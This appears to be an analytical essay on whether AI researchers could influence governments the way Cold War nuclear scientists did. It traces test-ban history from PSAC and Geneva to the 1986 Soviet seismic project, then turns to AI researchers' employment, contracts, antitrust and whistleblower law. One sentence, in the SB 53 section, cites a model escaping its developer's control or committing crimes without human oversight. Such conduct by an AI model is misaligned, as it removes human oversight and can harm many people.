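# Whether AI researchers could form an epistemic community like Cold War nuclear scientists

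## What an epistemic community is

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts whom governments consult on problems that officials cannot judge for themselves. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, tests of what counts as true, and a policy aim. During the Cold War, physicists, seismologists and military strategists formed such networks around nuclear weapons. Many of them worked for governments that distrusted one another, but they gave those governments some shared technical understanding of how nuclear tests show up on distant instruments, what a missile defence could stop, and which of the other side's promises each could verify for itself. That understanding contributed to treaties on nuclear testing and missile defence.

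Artificial intelligence (AI) puts governments in a similar position. Officials in Washington and Beijing have to decide how to treat a technology that few of them understand technically, and some of the people who build it warn that it could do as much harm as a nuclear war. Judging whether AI researchers could do for these governments what the nuclear experts did first requires understanding what an epistemic community is and how it gets officials to listen.

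### The definition and its four elements

In *Introduction*, which opened a 1992 special issue of the journal *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge in that domain. Members can be economists or engineers as well as natural scientists, and one community can include several disciplines. Four things that the members share make them a community. The American arms controllers, whose history Emanuel Adler wrote for the same issue in *The emergence of cooperation*, provide a plain example of each.

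Members of an epistemic community share values, which give them a reason to act. For the nuclear experts, the central value was that a nuclear war must not happen. As early as 1946, the strategist Bernard Brodie applied it to the armed forces, arguing that their chief purpose had been to win wars but from then on had to be to avert them.

Members of an epistemic community share causal beliefs about what produces a problem and therefore which policies would ease it. Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser to President Eisenhower, had directed the staff of a government study on nuclear defence and came away convinced that no defensive effort would prevent an enormous loss of life as long as the Soviet Union was ready to match it. Anyone who accepts this reasoning will look for safety in an agreement with Moscow sooner than in stronger defences.

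Members of an epistemic community share tests of validity, which are criteria they set themselves for deciding which claims hold up. A seismologist who claimed that instruments could detect a hidden underground explosion had to show it with records of ground motion and calculations that a colleague could repeat. Soviet and Western scientists could argue on those terms at the 1958 Conference of Experts in Geneva. Haas meant something narrower than a common faith in scientific method, because people who share that faith may still interpret ambiguous data in opposite ways.

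Finally, they share a policy aim, a practical project to which they apply their skill because they think it will make people better off. The arms controllers wanted negotiated limits on weapons, even though the other side would remain a rival.

Such a community can be small and can begin inside one country. Conferences, journals and joint research may then spread its ideas abroad until it has members in other countries. Haas advised identifying members by looking for names that recur on delegation lists and for people who draft background papers or brief diplomats. He was interested in their influence, and granted that what experts agree on may turn out to be false.

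### Professions, lobbies and protest movements

Many other groups bring knowledge or conviction to a policy debate. Haas sorted such groups by whether their members share values and whether they share causal beliefs. The nuclear examples in the last column illustrate his scheme.

| Group | Shared values | Shared causal beliefs | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Yes | Yes | The arms controllers |
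| Discipline or profession | No | Yes | Physicists as a body |
| Lobby or protest movement | Yes | No | Missile manufacturers; campaigners against the bomb |
| Legislators and government agencies | No | No | Congress; the Air Force |

Physicists as a profession agreed on how a bomb works but not on what to do about it, and some went on designing bombs while others campaigned for a test ban. Haas similarly distinguished between economists, who are a profession, and the Keynesians among them, who could form an epistemic community.

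An epistemic community differs most clearly from an interest group in how it responds to contrary evidence. Haas argued that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on because its goal never depended on the evidence. His example is the dispute over whaling, which involved biologists who studied whale populations, managers of the whaling industry and environmental campaigners. Only the biologists' position depended on the whale counts. This standard is demanding, and few experts say in advance which finding would make them withdraw.

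Protest movements were closer to the arms controllers, and the boundary between the two groups was not strict. The Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), an American peace organisation, had what Adler calls a radically different vision of peace, but it sometimes helped arms control. The wider peace movement also helped make room for arms control at a time when scientists who favoured full disarmament agreed to support it as a temporary measure.

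### How an idea became a treaty

Many ideas about the bomb competed in the United States after 1945. William Borden, writing in 1946, expected that a country could win a nuclear war and that the two sides would strike military targets and spare each other's cities. Others wanted to abolish the weapons or put them under a world government. The arms controllers started from the premise that two enemies can have a common interest in keeping their arsenals from going off. They included physicists who had worked in wartime laboratories, as well as economists and mathematicians from the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematician at RAND, studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy bombers and missiles before they left the ground. Such weakness is dangerous because it gives each side a motive to shoot first. Most senior officers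 found such theories odd because they seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not aim at Soviet forces.

Adler describes what followed in evolutionary terms. Experts produce a variety of ideas, and a government selects some of them for its own political reasons. The selected ideas then spread to the rival state, and if both sides keep them, they become institutions. In this case, the American government based its negotiating on the arms controllers' theory, and Soviet officials and scientists came to share enough of it for the two powers to sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972, which limited their defences against incoming missiles. Counterintuitively, both sides may be safer with limited defences, because a shield over one side's cities gives the other a reason to build more missiles to get through it.

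Between the first idea and the signing of an agreement, the experts thought through bargaining positions, proposed rules and ways of checking compliance, suggested conditions for withdrawal, and helped to persuade Congress. No one had fought a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders' expectations about such a war came from abstract models, which Adler calls "scientific" in quotation marks. Strategists who said that missile defences would make war more likely could therefore offer only an argument, whereas a seismologist could check a claim against a recorded explosion.

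The extent of the experts' influence is open to dispute. Structural realists, who explain states' behavior by the distribution of power among them, could read the ABM Treaty as an ordinary bargain between two countries that could each destroy the other. Adler answers that power alone does not explain the bargain's form or why leaders came to think of their interests in terms of arms control. His answer is plausible, but a single historical case cannot settle the question. Haas held that a sound study should compare countries where a community was active with countries where it was not, and should look at policy before and after the community's involvement.

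Adler also describes the arms control community as a coalition of factions. Some members believed that weapons were a serious cause of international tension, so cutting arsenals would calm relations. Others thought that tension came from clashing national interests and that arsenals were only a result of it. On a strict reading of Haas's definition, this disagreement about causes should have disqualified them. They still worked together because hardly anyone in either faction disputed the other's near-term recommendations. Adler concluded that an epistemic community can hold together on common ground against shared opponents. This lowers the bar considerably for AI researchers. Those who give very different survey answers about the risk of catastrophe might still qualify, provided they agree on the next few measures and on how to tell whether those measures work.

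### The objection that governments choose their experts

The main objection to the concept is that it gets the order of influence backwards. Critics argue that leaders already know what they want and choose experts who will justify it, and that leaders can conveniently blame those experts if the policy fails. Haas granted much of this. He accepted that leaders sometimes consult experts only to legitimise a policy, that the distribution of power between states limits what any expert network can achieve, and that politics tends to decide the issue when experts split into camps.

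His reply is that leaders are sometimes uncertain which policy serves their interests, whereas the objection assumes they know. After a shock, or when a problem is new and highly technical, a leader may be unable to tell who his allies will be, the usual procedures may give no guidance, and he may have no settled preference for an adviser to flatter. Experts who can explain cause and effect may then shape how he understands the national interest. Haas also pointed out that a community called in for political reasons may move policy towards goals its patrons never had in mind, and that authority given to experts in a crisis can outlast the crisis.

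But the reply works only under that condition. A government that feels sure of its interests has little reason to listen, and Haas reports research finding that links within informal networks of officials from different countries weakened as an issue became politically prominent. Adler's model accommodates the objection better, since selection by politicians is one of its stages. In his account, experts supply the options, which still gives them real influence because a government can hardly choose an option that no one has worked out.

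A related charge is that experts, even sincere ones, pass on the interests of whoever pays them. Haas thought this was partly true but overstated as a general rule. He cited atmospheric scientists employed by companies who, during the dispute over the ozone layer, stuck to their findings against their employers' immediate economic needs. The case shows that scientists can reach conclusions their employers would not want, but it does not show how often they do. That matters for AI because companies employ so many of the field's leading researchers.

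### The comparison with AI

People compare AI with nuclear weapons partly because both could do catastrophic harm. In 2023 hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued for an international body on the scale of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look to the nuclear domain for lessons. Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) finds that both technologies have peaceful and violent uses, emerged amid great-power rivalry, and need scarce physical inputs, which are enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb and advanced chips for a large AI model. But it considers the differences more important. A country can run power reactors without making bomb-grade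 material, but there is no similar way to separate harmless AI systems from harmful ones. Once a developer has released a model openly, little can stop its spread. And companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, too different from nuclear technology for the analogy to guide policy, and that the analogy makes people too hopeful about controlling who gets the models. *Today’s AI Threat*, a commentary from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, argues that equating AI with the sudden, extreme effects of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race more dangerous.

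Most of this dispute is about bombs and software. A comparison between the two groups of experts can still hold despite much of it, because officials need someone to explain any technology they cannot judge themselves. One difference that does apply to the experts is their ties to industry. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, sees a strong parallel between the two expert communities but finds the AI community closer to commercial interests than nuclear scientists on government programmes were.

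AI researchers are chiefly concerned with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They learn about a model's dangers largely through evaluations, which are structured tests of what it can do or tends to do. Many of the meetings between Chinese and Western researchers about those dangers are Track II dialogues, unofficial talks between experts and former officials whose results governments may take up or disown. Track I dialogues are official talks between governments.

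An epistemic community can gain technical authority, meaning that governments accept its experts' factual judgements even when those governments disagree with one another. Seven factors affect whether AI researchers could gain it. Two come from Haas's definition: shared beliefs about the danger, at least to the degree that Adler's coalition had them, and an agreed way of checking claims, as seismology provided for nuclear tests. Two more are how far the experts can speak independently of their employers and whether they can examine the technology closely enough to understand it. The last three are channels. Nuclear experts could draw on state technical bodies such as the weapons laboratories, had contact with their counterparts abroad, and had access to the officials who negotiated and decided.

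## How nuclear scientists came to influence test-ban talks

By the mid-1950s the United States and the Soviet Union were exploding hydrogen bombs in the open air. In 1954, fallout from an American test called BRAVO contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. Both governments came to see a need to discuss a test ban, but they disagreed about what should come first. The Soviet Union wanted to stop testing and set up monitoring later. The United States wanted monitoring in place first because it feared that the Soviet Union, a closed society, could test in secret. The talks therefore depended heavily on whether instruments could detect a hidden explosion. Scientists gained a part in the talks by working on this problem, first inside the White House, then at an official conference in Geneva, and much later through a private agreement with Moscow.

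### The President's Science Advisory Committee

For several years, most of the scientists President Eisenhower heard from about testing opposed a ban. Lewis Strauss chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. In June 1957 the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, came to the White House to argue for more tests. Rigden (2007), in *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*, quotes Teller as telling the president that a halt would be "a crime against humanity". The two men also promoted a "clean" hydrogen bomb with almost no fallout, which would have removed the public's main objection to testing. Eisenhower told reporters two days later to expect such a bomb within a few years, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods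 for Monitoring a CTBT*, point out that the bomb would have needed a very large yield, and to explode very high in the atmosphere, to come near the 95 per cent cleanliness its promoters spoke of.

Other scientists disagreed with Teller but had little access to the president. President Truman had created a Science Advisory Committee in 1951, but he placed it in the Office of Defense Mobilization and never asked its advice. Its members came close to resigning together. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and eleven days later Eisenhower called the committee in. Its chairman, Isidor Rabi of Columbia University, had become friends with Eisenhower when Eisenhower was the university's president. The others who attended included the physicist Hans Bethe of Cornell, James Killian and Jerome Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, James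 Fisk of Bell Laboratories, Edwin Land of the Polaroid company and Herbert Scoville of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Most worked for universities, research institutions or companies, and none came from the AEC's weapons laboratories. Rabi asked for a presidential science adviser, and Killian suggested a committee to support the adviser. Eisenhower gave Killian the post in November. According to the Eisenhower Library's *White House Office, Office of the Special Assistant for Science and Technology* (1977), Eisenhower moved the committee into the White House on 21 November and enlarged it as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC).

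Rabi had already used his new access to tell Eisenhower, on 29 October with Strauss in the room, that accepting the views of Teller and Lawrence had been a great mistake, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957). He argued for considering a test halt because it would favor the United States. The committee thought that the warhead for the coming Soviet long-range missile had a defect, which the Soviets would surely discover if they kept testing. Eisenhower replied that stopping would completely reverse the American position. He asked whether the rival groups of scientists respected one another, and Rabi said only that they had known each other for twenty years or more. Eisenhower wanted them to meet and reach a common view.

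In January 1958 a PSAC panel proposed a study of what each side would lose from a test halt and whether anyone could monitor one, and Eisenhower ordered it. Bethe chaired the study group, whose members came from PSAC, the Defense Department, the AEC and the CIA. The group found that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons (a kiloton is the force of a thousand tons of TNT). In his covering letter, Bethe (1958) told Killian that every member concurred, including those from the agencies most attached to testing.

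In a memorandum on its major actions, the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC, 1959) noted that Bethe's panel sent its report to the National Security Council without recommendations. PSAC supplied those in April, after three days of discussion at an air base in Puerto Rico. It concluded that a test halt would keep the United States technically ahead for at least several years, a lead the country could not otherwise hold, and it urged an agreement as soon as possible after the next American test series. Richards and Zavales instead attribute the judgement that a ban was worth its risks to Bethe's panel, which had no diplomats or political scientists on it. In their view, technical experts were answering a political question. Even if the memorandum is right that the panel made no recommendations, Bethe belonged to both bodies, so findings and advice were not clearly separated. Teller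 also had a substantive objection, that the panel had ignored deliberate evasion.

PSAC's panels worked on missiles, early warning and submarine detection, and in March 1958 its representatives presented a plan for high-altitude nuclear explosions to the National Security Council. This work made it hard for officials to dismiss its advice on a test ban as the view of people who disliked weapons.

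### The Geneva Conference of Experts

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. Eisenhower thought this a gimmick, since the Soviets had just finished a long test series and the Americans were about to begin one. On 8 April he proposed a meeting of technical experts instead. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first refused, saying that a test ban was a political matter. Eisenhower wrote again, calling technical studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Soviet officials took this to mean that the meeting would be a formality before a certain treaty, but the Americans meant the experts to find out whether a treaty was feasible. Khrushchev accepted in May, and the Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July, with a mandate to study how to detect violations of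 a possible agreement to suspend tests.

Scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada formed a single Western team, which met delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. Fisk led the Americans. The other two American delegates were Robert Bacher, also a PSAC member, and Lawrence, who represented opponents of a ban until illness forced him home. Yevgeni Fedorov headed the Soviet delegation, which included a very senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, while the State Department sent only three rather junior observers.

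*Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which Scoville wrote for intelligence officers, describes the bargaining. The Soviets spent the first two days seeking a promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. They then dropped the demand, and the talks became mostly technical. Soviet scientists tended to argue from simplified theory that detection was easy, and the Americans answered with statistics. When the Soviets presented calculations of how far away listening posts could detect an explosion in the air, three Western scientists spent the night analyzing more than 200 observations of real tests and found much shorter ranges. The Soviets accepted the Western figures with minor changes.

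The Soviets were slower to concede on aircraft. The West wanted planes to collect radioactive debris, but the Soviets feared spying and insisted that ground stations were enough, though they had no data to support this. After several weeks, apparently spent waiting for instructions, they agreed that a country's own planes could carry foreign observers over its territory. Many American delegates had arrived believing that Moscow hoped to keep testing in secret while the West stopped. Scoville reports that every Western representative he discussed this with had changed his mind by the end. One reason was that the Soviets kept pressing for a system that could detect explosions as small as one kiloton, which a country planning to cheat would be unlikely to want. His account is good evidence of what Western scientists came to believe, though they could still have been wrong about Soviet intentions.

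Underground explosions were the most difficult case. The experts had seismic signals from only one contained underground nuclear test, the 1.7-kiloton RAINIER shot in Nevada in September 1957. From these they had to estimate how explosions of other sizes would look on distant instruments and how often earthquakes would resemble them. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of one-kiloton events would take about 650 stations worldwide, whereas Fedorov had proposed 100 to 110. Sir William Penney, head of the British delegation, proposed a compromise that raised the threshold to five kilotons, and the conference recommended a system based on his design.

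The experts' control system would have 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten on ships. Each land post would need about 30 specialists, and 15 to 20 posts would be on Soviet soil. The experts expected the system to identify 90 per cent of seismic events equivalent to five kilotons or more, which would leave 20 to 100 unexplained events a year for inspectors to investigate on site. They did not settle who would send the inspectors. The West wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection, and the Soviets wanted a control commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member country.

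The conference closed on 21 August 1958. The next day Eisenhower proposed that treaty negotiations begin on 31 October and offered to suspend American tests for a year from that date. All three nuclear powers tested heavily in the weeks before then. The American series, HARDTACK II, included eight underground explosions, two of which produced seismic data good enough to check the Geneva estimates. In January 1959 the chief American negotiator, James Wadsworth, told Tsarapkin that the system could reliably identify explosions only from about 20 kilotons, four times the agreed threshold. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions, whereas the Geneva experts had estimated 20 to 100.

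Soviet negotiators refused to consider the new data because the seismometers were not identical to those specified at Geneva. That objection was legalistic, but the Soviet scientists also had better arguments when a joint working group took up the dispute late in 1959. Fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded the two explosions were calibrated well enough to measure their size, and the two sides disagreed over which readings to include in the average. The Americans presented a theory that a country could cheat by muffling an explosion in a large cavity. The working group could not agree on a joint statement, so it attached the separate views of its three delegations to its report.

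The American correction was much further from the truth than the Geneva estimate it replaced. Romney had estimated that between 100 and 500 of the confusing earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union and China. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s seismologists knew the number was about zero. They also conclude that if governments had built the 1958 network, it would have performed far better than negotiators then thought a comprehensive ban required.

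Reaching a technical agreement before the science was settled brought the governments to the negotiating table, and a pause in testing followed. But the experts had turned a rough estimate from one explosion into a number of posts and a threshold, and each side had made political concessions to reach those figures. A later correction, even an honest one, then looked like an attempt to reopen the bargain. The two sides had not agreed on how to admit new data, so the Soviets could reject measurements because of the equipment used. The Americans, for their part, treated their own correction as more certain than they should have. It rested on two explosions, and the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, from a panel Killian had appointed to look for improvements, warned about the small sample.

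The panel, chaired by Lloyd Berkner, also asked for about $18 million a year for better instruments and research, when American seismology received about $0.7 million a year in national support. Congress provided most of the money for seismology, and within a decade the results had removed most of the original doubt. It would have helped to give the 1958 figures error ranges and to agree on joint research and a date for revising the figures. An AI agreement that based its limits on today's evaluations would need similar provisions, because later results could make the limits look too strict or too lax.

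### Pugwash and the years between

The negotiations ended in 1963 with the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It still allowed underground tests, partly because governments doubted that seismology could reliably detect violations of a ban on them. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. Historians disagree about how much scientists contributed to the treaty, since public alarm over fallout and the leaders' own wish for a ban also helped bring it about.

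Official conferences took place only when governments wanted them. Between them, scientists from both blocs met at the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, an unofficial (Track II) dialogue named after the Nova Scotia village where it began in July 1957. The conferences grew out of a 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists called for a meeting to assess the danger of nuclear weapons.

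Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who became vice-president of the Academy of Sciences in 1978, took part in this wider network. *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025) describes talks in which Velikhov and the American physicist Richard Garwin discussed cutting each arsenal to 2,000 warheads and then to 1,000, when the Soviet Union had about 30,000 and the United States about 20,000. No government adopted these figures then, and it is hard to trace a particular treaty clause to Pugwash. Pugwash's more durable contribution was to let people on both sides get to know each other. From 1982 Velikhov also chaired the Soviet Academy's committee for arms-control talks with its American counterpart. In 1983 he received in Moscow the leaders of the Federation of American Scientists, a disarmament group founded by veterans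 of the wartime bomb project and chaired at the time by the physicist Frank von Hippel.

### The 1986 seismic agreement

Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, suspended Soviet nuclear tests in the summer of 1985 and said that verification would be no obstacle to a ban. The Reagan administration opposed a ban and claimed that the Soviets had probably violated the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. With no official project in prospect, Velikhov turned to private scientists. At a conference in Copenhagen that October, he told von Hippel that Moscow would let a foreign group place seismometers around its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

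Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, was already arguing for stations around both countries' test sites. According to Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, he presented the plan at a workshop in Moscow on 22 May 1986, and six days later Velikhov signed for the Academy and Adrian DeWind, the NRDC's chairman, signed for the Americans. The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and obtained an export licence in little more than a week. Seismologists from the University of California, San Diego, and the universities of Nevada and Colorado supplied the expertise, and much of the first equipment was on loan. They and their Soviet colleagues had the first station running on 9 July and two more by the end of August, all about 200 kilometres from the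 test site. There was strong opposition in the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's highest body, but von Hippel and colleagues recall that the Americans were taking measurements in July.

Not all the scientists shared the NRDC's purpose. One seismologist said in the Los Angeles Times' *2 UCSD Scientists Will Check Soviet Nuclear Tests* that he wanted to keep his distance from any political leanings the organisation had. He suspected the Soviets had motives other than science, but thought the experiments were worth doing anyway. Scientists with that attitude helped the project, because opponents of a ban could not say that everyone who took the measurements had wanted a particular result.

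When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it required the teams to switch off the stations around each of its tests, and Cochran reported that they were off about half the time in the following weeks. He argued that this did little harm because the project was meant to show that instruments could confirm the absence of secret tests, and the shutdowns gave the NRDC formal advance notice of the declared ones.

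The rest of the time the stations recorded background noise, earthquakes, industrial explosions and American tests in Nevada. These records were relevant to the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit. Seismic waves weaken less in the rock beneath the Kazakh site than beneath Nevada, so an explosion in Kazakhstan looks larger from far away than an equal one in Nevada. American officials had not corrected enough for this difference, so they had overestimated Soviet yields. Scientists used the Nevada signals recorded in Kazakhstan to measure the difference more directly, and the preliminary analysis was consistent with Soviet compliance. Other seismologists had already been revising the correction on other grounds, so the new data strengthened an emerging conclusion.

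Washington was slower than Moscow to grant access. The administration let Soviet seismologists into the United States for only seven days and refused to let them see the proposed sites in Nevada unless they first witnessed an American nuclear test and a demonstration of its preferred method of measuring yield. The Soviets declined, so the two teams, working in California, chose the Nevada sites from slides, rock samples and geological maps.

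The precedent probably mattered more than the data, because a private group had gained the access to Soviet territory that American negotiators had sought for decades. On 8 August 1986 Representative Edward Markey showed the project's first seismogram on the floor of the House of Representatives, which voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton, provided the Soviets kept to their own halt. In 1987 an NRDC delegation inspected a disputed Soviet radar in Siberia, and in 1989 American scientists measured radiation from a real warhead on a Soviet cruiser, over the objections of Yuli Khariton, the Soviet Union's chief bomb designer. The two governments began their own joint measurements in 1988, when their weapons laboratories worked at each other's test sites.

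Von Hippel and colleagues, who include two of the project's organisers, link the seismometers to the vote in Congress that led to the end of American testing, and then to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The first step is well supported, since Markey used the seismogram in the debate, but the later ones are less certain. Congress did not order an end to testing until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, and the treaty has still not entered into force because the United States and eight other countries have not ratified it.

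### Conditions for influence

In each case, a leader was open to a ban before the scientists presented their arguments. Eisenhower had suspected for some time that a halt to testing would preserve an American lead, and Gorbachev had stopped testing on his own initiative. Evidence alone did little when a leader was opposed. Reagan's officials kept their visa rules despite the Kazakh data, and the project gained its influence in the United States through Congress instead.

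The experts also had the backing of someone with authority. PSAC reported to the president, and the Geneva delegates represented governments. The NRDC held no official position, but its partner was the vice-president of the Soviet Academy, a friend of Gorbachev's since their student days. The experts' independence from the state varied more. Independence helped PSAC challenge the AEC and let the NRDC act when the US government would not. The Soviet scientists at Geneva lacked that independence, but they accepted Western data that went against their first position once their government had decided it wanted an agreement.

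All three groups did best on questions that measurement could narrow, such as how small an explosion a given network could detect. They had much less success with how much risk of cheating was acceptable or who could order an inspection, and the Geneva talks stalled on such points even when the scientists were close to agreement. The groups could also lose their standing quickly. According to the American Institute of Physics' *United States. President's Science Advisory Committee*, President Nixon disbanded PSAC in 1973, sixteen years after Eisenhower had brought it into the White House.

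## Who employs AI researchers and how freely they can speak

Isidor Rabi and Hans Bethe both held university chairs, so neither depended on the AEC for a living when they challenged its views on testing. Many leading AI researchers have no comparable post outside their employer. They work for companies that compete to build the models they might need to warn about, and part of their pay is usually a stake in the company. The nuclear scientists were not necessarily freer, because a Cold War government could punish a dissenting physicist in ways that no company can punish its staff.

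### One customer or many rivals

American weapons physicists had, in effect, one customer, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). It owned the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories, although the University of California ran both under contract and employed Lawrence and Teller as professors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept data on weapon design secret until the commission chose to release them, and anyone who passed them on illegally could go to prison. But scientists with security clearances could still argue with one another inside the government using the same secret results, as Bethe's panel did in 1958.

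Commercial secrecy separates researchers by company. OpenAI can keep what it learns about an unreleased model from researchers at Google and Anthropic. It can also keep most of it from government officials, unless a law requires it to report.

AI research was moving into companies well before the current boom. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, matched published papers with US Census Bureau employment records and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. By 2019, 68 per cent of them worked in industry, up from 48 per cent in 2001. These figures count almost every employer outside higher education as industry and end three years before the release of ChatGPT.

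Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey, has newer figures for people starting their careers. Of 442 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who took jobs in companies, universities or government in 2024, 288 (65 per cent) joined companies, 145 joined universities and nine joined governments. The company share was 77 per cent in 2022. It fell because the number going to universities nearly doubled while the number going to companies hardly changed.

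Universities still produce most AI papers, 68 per cent in 2024 against 11.5 per cent for companies, but paper counts are a poor guide to who has first-hand knowledge of the most advanced systems. Stanford HAI reports that companies working alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, while universities working alone produced one. An AI professor may be as free to speak as Bethe was at Cornell, but Bethe also had a clearance and consulted for Los Alamos, which gave him first-hand knowledge of the weapons.

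### Pay, contracts and publication

Higher pay in industry gives researchers a strong reason to stay on good terms with companies. Akcigit and colleagues estimate that the top 1 per cent in industry earned $1.94 million in 2021 (in 2015 dollars), compared with $392,000 for the top academics. AI companies also pay staff partly in equity, which typically vests, or becomes the employee's own, over several years. A researcher with doubts about safety gives up unvested equity by leaving early, but staying until it vests means holding savings that could shrink if the public came to distrust the company.

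Some researchers speak out despite losing equity. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill all humans, and the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that his resignation went viral and helped start a month of argument in Washington over whether to slow AI development.

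Contracts restrict speech more directly. A confidentiality agreement protects particular information, whereas a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism even when every fact in it is public. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that year, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the terms.

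In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Whistleblower law was little help, because it protects people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared came from conduct that was not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all the signatories who still worked at OpenAI.

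Companies also decide what their researchers may publish. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who moved permanently from a university to industry wrote 65 per cent fewer papers a year on average, while their patents rose by 530 per cent. Some of the drop in papers may be because industry jobs leave less time for writing. The number of company papers among the 100 most cited AI publications of each year fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. This leaves scientists elsewhere with fewer results from the leading companies to check.

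### Competition law

Researchers who want to act together across companies also have to worry about the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, which forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade. If rival companies agreed to delay their next models, a court could treat this as an agreement to limit output, and a concern for safety might not excuse it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Act does not let competitors decide among themselves that competition is harmful.

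Under the Noerr–Pennington doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in the 1960s, antitrust law allows competitors to petition the government jointly, even for measures that would restrict competition. It is therefore legally safer for AI employees to ask the federal government to coordinate a slowdown than for their companies to arrange one privately. Ordinary researchers face little legal danger in sharing an opinion about risk. Chief scientists and executives face more, because they control training schedules and their conversations with rivals could look like the start of an agreement. The weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore were also rivals, but the federal government owned both and could order them to cooperate.

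### What whistleblower law now protects

California addressed part of the 2024 complaint with *SB 53*, a law on frontier models that took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers who have used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model, and it puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the law bars contracts that prevent employees from disclosing catastrophic risks or violations of the law.

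The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two levels of protection. Any employee may report a violation of the law, including a company's false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents may report a catastrophic risk when no one has broken a law. The risk must be that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping its developer's or user's control. A researcher's concern that a model could help a human criminal carry out a large cyberattack falls outside this definition.

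Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief their boards every quarter. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, and can recover legal fees if they win. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a large developer. The law does not protect contractors or outside testing firms from retaliation. That is a serious gap if companies come to rely on embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with continuing access to its models and staff. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the law also leaves out risks from lawful federal activity, and points out that the atomic tests in Nevada were lawful and still harmed people's health.

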